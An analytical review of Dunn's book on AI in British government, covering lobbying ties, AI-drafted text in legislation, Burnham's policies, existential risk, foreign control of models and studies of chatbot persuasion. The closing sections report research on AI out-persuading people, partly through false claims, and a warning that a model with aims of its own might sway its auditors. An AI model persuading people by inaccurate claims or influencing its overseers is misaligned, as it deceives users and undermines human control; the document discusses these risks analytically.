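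Dunn gives examples of people moving between the tech industry and the public sector in both directions. Doug Gurr, who used to run Amazon UK, now runs the competition regulator, and Matt Brittin, who was a Google executive for 18 years, runs the BBC. Sunak now advises Microsoft and Anthropic, and George Osborne has a job at OpenAI. Osborne is a weak example of a minister thinking about his next employer, since he left the Treasury in 2016, when OpenAI was a few months old. Sunak is a better example, because his government founded the institute that tests these companies' models. However, Dunn does not identify any decision that Sunak skewed in their favour.

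Dunn has stronger evidence in the cabinet meeting. Hassabis, who told ministers what AI could do for them, runs part of Google. Blair's institute, which supplied the £37bn figure, gets most of its money from the foundation of Larry Ellison, a co-founder of the software and cloud company Oracle. These ties don't make the advice wrong, but a cabinet that hears about a product mainly from people with a stake in selling it should want a second opinion. Dunn mentions no sceptic who spoke that day.

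### Where Dunn found AI in use

Dunn reports three striking uses of AI at the top of British politics, and his evidence for them varies a good deal.

Dunn's evidence is strongest on MPs' speeches. Tom Tugendhat, the former security minister, told him on the record that he had sat through three hours of speeches containing the same telltale phrases. Tugendhat then accused his colleagues, in the chamber, of reading out "ChatGPT-generated press releases". One of the phrases was "I rise to speak", which chatbots pick up from the US Congress. MPs also used it before chatbots existed, so it doesn't prove that any particular speaker used one. Counting how often the phrase appears in Hansard, the official record of debates, before and after November 2022 would be a fairer test.

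Dunn gives less evidence for his claim about the Spending Review. He writes that the government used AI to analyse departments' bids for money, but names no source, and says that foreign software "helps decide" how much Britain spends on schools and hospitals. Analysing could mean searching and summarising thousands of pages, or scoring the bids against each other. Dunn's wording is fair if Treasury officials used a model to rank the bids, but if they used it to find every mention of flood defences, it had very little influence on the decisions.

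The text in the unnamed act of parliament is the most important of the three and the hardest to check. The officials joked that they had "got there first" when they read, on 20 April 2025, that the United Arab Emirates planned to write laws with AI, so the drafting probably happened before then. They worked on bringing AI into government, but Dunn does not say that any of them drafted the bill. He then generalises from text in one act to the claim that "British laws are already being written by AI".

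Other official work with AI on legislation does not involve drafting. The No 10 data team, for example, now uses AI to help analyse the existing statute book, according to a summary of a talk by one of its members, Mulgrew (2026), in *Rewiring the State*.

### Whether AI should draft laws

When Dunn asked Case whether he saw a problem with AI writing British law, Case asked in reply "why on Earth would you resist a technology" that could save so much time. The linguist Emily Bender gave Dunn a reason: "Writing is thinking. Reading is thinking." A court case decades from now may depend on one word of an act, so somebody should have chosen that word with care. Dunn goes further and calls lawmaking a moral act, which "requires belief and responsibility".

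Case is right about a lot of legislation. When a government renames a department, someone has to change the old name throughout the statute book, and people learn nothing from doing that by hand. But he assumes that drafting is what delays laws. Often the delay comes from waiting for ministers to decide or for time to hold a debate, and faster drafting doesn't shorten either wait.

Bender's argument is strongest where the policy is unsettled. A lawyer who tries to define "worker" in a bill may discover that the minister never decided whether the word covers freelancers, and go back to ask. An LLM can write a smooth definition that settles the question without anyone noticing it was open. It can also list the open questions, if the lawyer thinks to ask for them. Dunn's version has a weakness that Bender's doesn't. He wants the people in power to do the thinking, but specialist lawyers, not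 ministers or MPs, already draft government bills, on instructions from departments.

British government has long relied on this kind of delegation. In the lecture *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service*, Romeo (2026), Case's successor but one as cabinet secretary, recalled a 1943 judgment that treats officials' decisions as the minister's own. The arrangement works because a minister can ask officials for their reasons and discipline those who are careless. Nobody can discipline a model, so whoever approves its draft must remain responsible for it.

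Having a lawyer check every line would meet much of the objection, since by Bender's own account reading is thinking too, and the lawyer can take responsibility for the result. It would not meet all of it, because a checker will catch a wrong cross-reference more easily than a missing exception, when nothing on the page shows that it is missing. The checker must also work out what each clause should do, which is a large part of the drafter's job. More time is therefore saved when the checking is light. Light checking may be fine for a change of name, but for a new criminal offence, Case would have to show that a proper check still leaves much time to save.

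In *What the Cabinet Secretary's new Frontier Teams will need*, Loosemore (2026) describes how he used LLMs to build a website that tells people when their council collects the bins. Loosemore, who worked at the Government Digital Service in its early days, advises departments to build with AI but, for now, to run services without it. His site gives the same answer every time, from code that anyone can read and test. An act of parliament is also fixed and public, however it was written, and MPs, peers and judges can all read it. A chatbot's summary of a minister's briefing is new each time, and perhaps only the minister reads it. By that standard, the routine summaries and emails that Dunn mentions in passing are more worrying than the act he opens with.

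### What Burnham has kept and changed

Andy Burnham's government has kept the policy of adopting AI and put a more powerful body in charge of it. Four days after he took office in July 2026, Burnham set up an AI Taskforce to lead the use of AI across the public sector. Its chair is Vallance, who had introduced Hassabis to Starmer's cabinet. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), Vallance reports directly to the prime minister, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, now attends cabinet. The AI Security Institute also moved to the centre of government.

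Burnham also broke up the science department. The UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* (2026) justifies this by saying that technology is the basis of all sectors rather than a separate one. AI policy went to the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, while the Government Digital Service went to the culture department, a change that the Institute for Government described as mostly a return to older arrangements. The people who set AI strategy and the people who build digital services once again answer to different ministers, which was one source of the rivalry in Dunn's account. Burnham scrapped the planned digital ID scheme, which *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) called his most conspicuous shift in technology policy.

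Ministers now talk more like Dunn about dependence on foreign suppliers. In August they opened a £100m competition for British AI companies to improve public services (HM Treasury, *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, 2026). In October the new chancellor, John Healey, added £60m to a fund that invests in such companies, and Narayan said Britain could not "rely entirely on technology built overseas". The same package (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026) includes a laboratory to detect biological threats, which will run partly on up to £200m of model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic.

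The tone on risk has changed more. On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that humans must always keep control of AI, and announced a cabinet committee on the subject, which he would chair, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He was speaking of systems that might improve themselves without human direction. Policy still favours more use of chatbots that draft emails for officials. Romeo wants small "Frontier Teams" inside departments to redesign public services with AI. Loosemore supports the idea, but he fears that a new £50m AI fund will tempt them to buy "a chatbot here and a copilot licence there".

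## What Dunn thinks is dangerous about AI

Early in *The silent coup*, Dunn says that his story is about power, not about whether AI will become sentient, make his readers rich or take their jobs. He fears that foreign companies and governments will control the models Britain relies on, and that these models are very good at persuading people. British ministers first took up AI danger out of fear that advanced systems might escape human control, and Dunn has never quite said what he thinks of that possibility.

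### The Bletchley Park summit

Sunak's summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the US and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. The signatories agreed to study the risks together and backed a scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal. On the second day a smaller group, without China, agreed with leading developers that governments should test new models before release, though this and the summit's other commitments were voluntary.

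Dunn thinks Sunak had little choice because Britain had no foundation model of its own, so it could host discussions but had no say in how the technology developed. This is too strong, since the EU also had few models, yet in 2024 it passed an AI Act that binds developers who sell there. Britain is a smaller market, though, and Dunn reports that people with interests in the industry remind ministers that Silicon Valley can do without it.

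Dunn was there when Sunak interviewed Elon Musk that week, and it lowered his opinion of Sunak further. He told Marx that the interview was embarrassing. According to StationLM's transcript, he said that Sunak "could not have been more obviously pitching for a job" and that Britain was having to sing for its supper. Dunn said this in May 2026, after Sunak had gone to work for AI companies, so hindsight may have made his account harsher. But the New Statesman had also called the interview embarrassing at the time.

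Others think Sunak's efforts worked. Burnham told MPs in November 2026 that Sunak deserved credit for setting up the AI Security Institute, which he called "a global asset" (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Ough, no admirer of Burnham, calls it the world's leading institute of its kind, and Dunn writes that it is "still regarded as a global leader". That is in tension with Dunn's view that Britain could only host the conversation, because the institute has become an authority on other people's foundation models without owning one. But it depends on developers' cooperation, since no British law requires a company to hand over a model.

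### Existential risk

In the 2024 article, Dunn argued that no other investment fad had played so well on "the promise of danger". He noted that many Victorian politicians owned railway shares, but Parliament never agreed that trains might threaten humanity's existence. Gary Marcus told him that technology leaders "get power" by suggesting they are close to building something magical, and that people then treat them "like saints, or kings".

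There is some truth in this. Hassabis went from briefing Sunak on the dangers of AI to promoting its benefits to Starmer's cabinet. But Dunn also reports a former official's recollection that Nick Clegg, then lobbying for Meta, complained about the government's focus on safety: "You're putting people off AI". Warnings probably help the companies that want to look responsible and annoy the rest, and a warning that helps a company can still be true.

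Dunn is ruder about people who make grand predictions about AI. A senior AI adviser to the government pointed him to the writing of Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had fired in April 2024 after about a year. In a long essay, Aschenbrenner forecast "billions of vastly superhuman AI agents" by the end of the decade, with perhaps a few hundred researchers in control of them. Dunn groups him with Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose 2023 manifesto promised that our descendants would live in the stars. On the podcast, Dunn said that some of his conversations with officials had an "oddly quasi religious feeling", and that people in robes had usually made this sort of argument in the past.

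The comparison blurs a disagreement between Andreessen and Aschenbrenner. Andreessen doesn't want anyone to slow AI down, and wrote that deaths that AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". (Dunn applies this to anyone who questions whether an AI company should have NHS data, but the example is his, not Andreessen's.) Aschenbrenner feared that companies would lose control of superhuman systems or let China steal them.

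A forecast's religious tone is a reason to check it carefully, but doesn't make it wrong. Aschenbrenner expected progress to speed up once AI could do AI research. In November 2026 the AI Security Institute told Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. Aschenbrenner was right about the direction, though this is still a long way from billions of superhuman agents.

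Dunn does not try to refute the fear that AI could cause human extinction. Asked about people who believe it, he said, "I don't know enough to say whether or not they're right". He also reports, without mockery, a warning about superintelligence from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. A business editor can reasonably leave the question to others, but it is less reasonable to do so while suggesting that the fear is mainly useful to the people selling AI.

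Many people who hold this fear have nothing to sell. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and Bengio is an academic. That year, both signed a statement organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it too, but a sales motive can't explain why Hinton and Bengio did. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. Researchers have no proven record of forecasting such things, and those who were worried may have been more likely to respond, but the concern clearly extends well beyond company executives.

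On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham read MPs parts of a letter from the AI Security Institute. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". It also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, signed the letter (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Henry de Zoete is the adviser who, in Dunn's account, brought the AI companies' first warnings to Downing Street in 2022.

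Burnham wants the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

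Narayan, the AI minister, said he was "incredibly worried" that AI could lead to human extinction, according to Orlowski's column in spiked. Orlowski thinks this fear is collaborative science fiction, and that politicians like it because it lets Britain lead the world in regulation. It is harder to dismiss Burnham's evidence to MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

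Dunn's suspicion about the companies' motives still applies, because Burnham also consulted them. He spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before the hearing, and told Byrne, the Labour MP questioning him, that even people in the labs were worried. If the companies hoped their warnings would win them influence, those warnings may also have exposed them to inspection, since Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside the labs.

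### Foreign control

Google bought DeepMind, a London company, for £400m in 2014. Dunn blames Clegg, then deputy prime minister, and Vince Cable, the business secretary, for doing nothing about it, but they would have struggled to stop the sale. At the time, ministers could intervene in takeovers only on narrow grounds, such as national security or media ownership, and Parliament didn't give them far broader powers until 2021. Staying independent would also have been expensive for DeepMind, which lost £477m in 2019 alone, a loss Google could afford. The head of one British AI company told Dunn that the government's investments in AI looked "laughable" beside Wall Street's.

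Dunn compares the sale with the history of the atomic bomb. Britain started work on a bomb first, then let the US take over, and it now leases its Trident missiles from the US Navy, while France built its own deterrent. He leaves out that the US shut Britain out after the war, and that Britain tested its own bomb in 1952, more than seven years before France. The missiles are a better comparison. Britain builds the submarines and warheads, and the prime minister can order a launch without American permission, but the force would decay over time without American support. Dependence on a rented AI model is in one way worse, since the owner could withdraw it overnight from officials who use it for everyday work such as summarising briefings.

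France's position is less independent than Dunn implies. Mistral is a private company, and Andreessen's venture firm led one of its funding rounds in 2023.

Dunn gives good evidence that foreign governments want to shape AI models. Chinese law requires generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and he saw a demonstration of a teaching tool in which an avatar, in the version sold to Chinese schools, discussed with a student how well the city government was doing. He says that large numbers of British businesses use DeepSeek, a Chinese model. In the US, Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Dunn writes that the administration's principles would sit behind every answer given to hundreds of millions of users. That goes too far, because the order covers only models that federal agencies buy. But a developer might adjust a single model to suit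 its biggest customer, and then everyone else would get that version too.

The administration also declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it normally applies to Chinese companies, after Anthropic resisted its demands. This is probably Dunn's best example, because it shows that an American company can resist political pressure and that it can be penalised for doing so. A British department that relied on such a company could find its supplier in a dispute that didn't involve Britain.

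Dunn is less convincing when he tries to demonstrate political bias in AI models. He invites readers to google "Biden dementia", which produced an AI summary, and then "Trump dementia", which did not. He admits that results vary, but even if they didn't, two searches couldn't distinguish political favouritism from caution about a sitting president or legal concerns. A fair test would try many politicians, in and out of office, over several weeks. The example does illustrate that the owner decides when the software answers.

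His Venezuela example has a more ordinary explanation. On 3 January 2026, hours after American forces had entered the country, ChatGPT's answer to a Wired reporter was that the US had not invaded. A model's training stops at some date, and without a web search it has no information about later events. The answer was wrong and absurdly confident, but there is no sign that anyone wanted ChatGPT to give it.

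Dunn also cites a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which asked four chatbots hundreds of questions about Russia's war in Ukraine. Nearly a fifth of the answers cited Russian state media or sources linked to Russian intelligence. He attributes this to "poisoned" training data, meaning websites set up so that models will learn from them. But a chatbot that cites a page has usually found it in a web search. Poisoned training data and propaganda in search results need different defences, and owning the model would not prevent either.

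Dunn quotes a system prompt that told Grok, the chatbot from Musk's xAI, to "avoid giving any answers that are woke". A department that builds its own tool on a foreign model can write its own system prompt, but it can't so easily undo what the developer trained into the model. When James Phillips, the former Downing Street adviser, tried to warn a group of MPs in 2021 that models could reflect somebody else's politics, one of them asked him what AI was.

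Dunn's first concern on the podcast was the more mundane danger of vendor lock-in, which is dependence on a supplier whose product has become too expensive or difficult to replace. He said that a company builds part of a system cheaply, the government extends it, and when the price rises, ministers find that replacing it would take five or ten years. According to StationLM's transcript, he said some companies had charged just £1 to begin with. He didn't name any, but Palantir, an American data company, fits the description. It charged the NHS £1 for its first pandemic work in 2020, and three years later a group it led won a contract worth up to £330m, though the group had to compete for it.

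Language models may be easier to replace than such systems, because rival models accept the same plain-English instructions. Switching gets harder once staff have tested hundreds of procedures against one model's behaviour, or when the chatbot is bundled with the department's email. A government that wants to be able to switch can run the same tasks on two suppliers' models from the start, at some extra cost. A Downing Street spokesperson told Dunn that Britain should develop what it could, but "you can't seal your borders off".

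### Persuasion

Dunn bases his claim that chatbots are persuasive on *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Several of the researchers, including Hackenburg, worked at the AI Security Institute. The team recruited 76,977 British adults online and had them discuss political issues with one of 19 LLMs. Each person rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The team compared people whose chatbot had tried to persuade them with a control group.

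In the average condition, the chatbot moved opinion by 9.4 points. With the best combination of model, training and instructions, the estimated effect was 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. In one experiment, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

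The chatbots persuaded people mainly by giving them many facts, or claims that sounded like facts. Telling a model to use information raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Some techniques that human campaigners use, such as appealing to the other person's moral values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point.

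Overall, 81% of the claims were rated accurate, but accuracy fell from 78% to 62% for the newer of two GPT-4o versions when the researchers told it to use information. Dunn suggests that a model makes false claims either because it has learned that they persuade better or because it has run out of true ones and is "bullshitting". Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence for the second explanation. When they told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

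None of this establishes that LLMs are built "not to calculate, but to convince". The researchers told the chatbots to change people's minds. They did not test what happens when a chatbot is given a different instruction, such as a minister's request for a summary of a briefing. An experiment closer to Dunn's fear would give officials summaries from models with different hidden instructions and see whether the officials made different decisions.

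One comparison does lend him some support. The two versions of GPT-4o were the same size and differed only in the further training OpenAI gave them. The newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed. A routine update could therefore make a model that a department uses more persuasive and less accurate, without anyone having planned it.

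Later experiments make the ability look more impressive and the effect less lasting. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The chatbots beat the debaters by 4.6 points. Of the people who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to a chatbot, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. But when the researchers limited the chatbot to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters they had coached. Its advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote about 294 words a reply almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54.

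Five to ten months later, the chatbots' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A former official told Dunn of a fear that AI might come to "persuade people to do anything", but the measured effect was much weaker than that. The participants were also paid volunteers, and most voters will not spend a quarter of an hour arguing about policy with a chatbot. For officials who consult one every day, however, the next conversation may come before the effect of the last has worn off. Participants also could not reliably tell when a chatbot was making false claims.

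Hinton had made a similar point to the British government soon after ChatGPT's launch. According to someone at his meeting with Alex Burghart, then a Cabinet Office minister, Hinton said that Trump had sent a mob to the Capitol "just from tweeting" and that nobody thought Trump was superintelligent, then asked what a superintelligence on Twitter could get people to do. Officials had been imagining chatbots that launched nuclear weapons. Hinton thought that was a risk too, but Dunn reports that he considered persuasion the more pressing concern.

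Dunn worries mainly about the owner behind the chatbot and sets aside Hinton's worry about the chatbot itself, but both men fear AI's ability to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that persuasive AI could give power to its suppliers, who decide which positions their models will argue for, and that a model with aims of its own might sway the people who audit it. A British-owned model would reduce the first risk but not the second. Burnham's guardrails would let experts inspect a model, but they don't address which country's companies own it.
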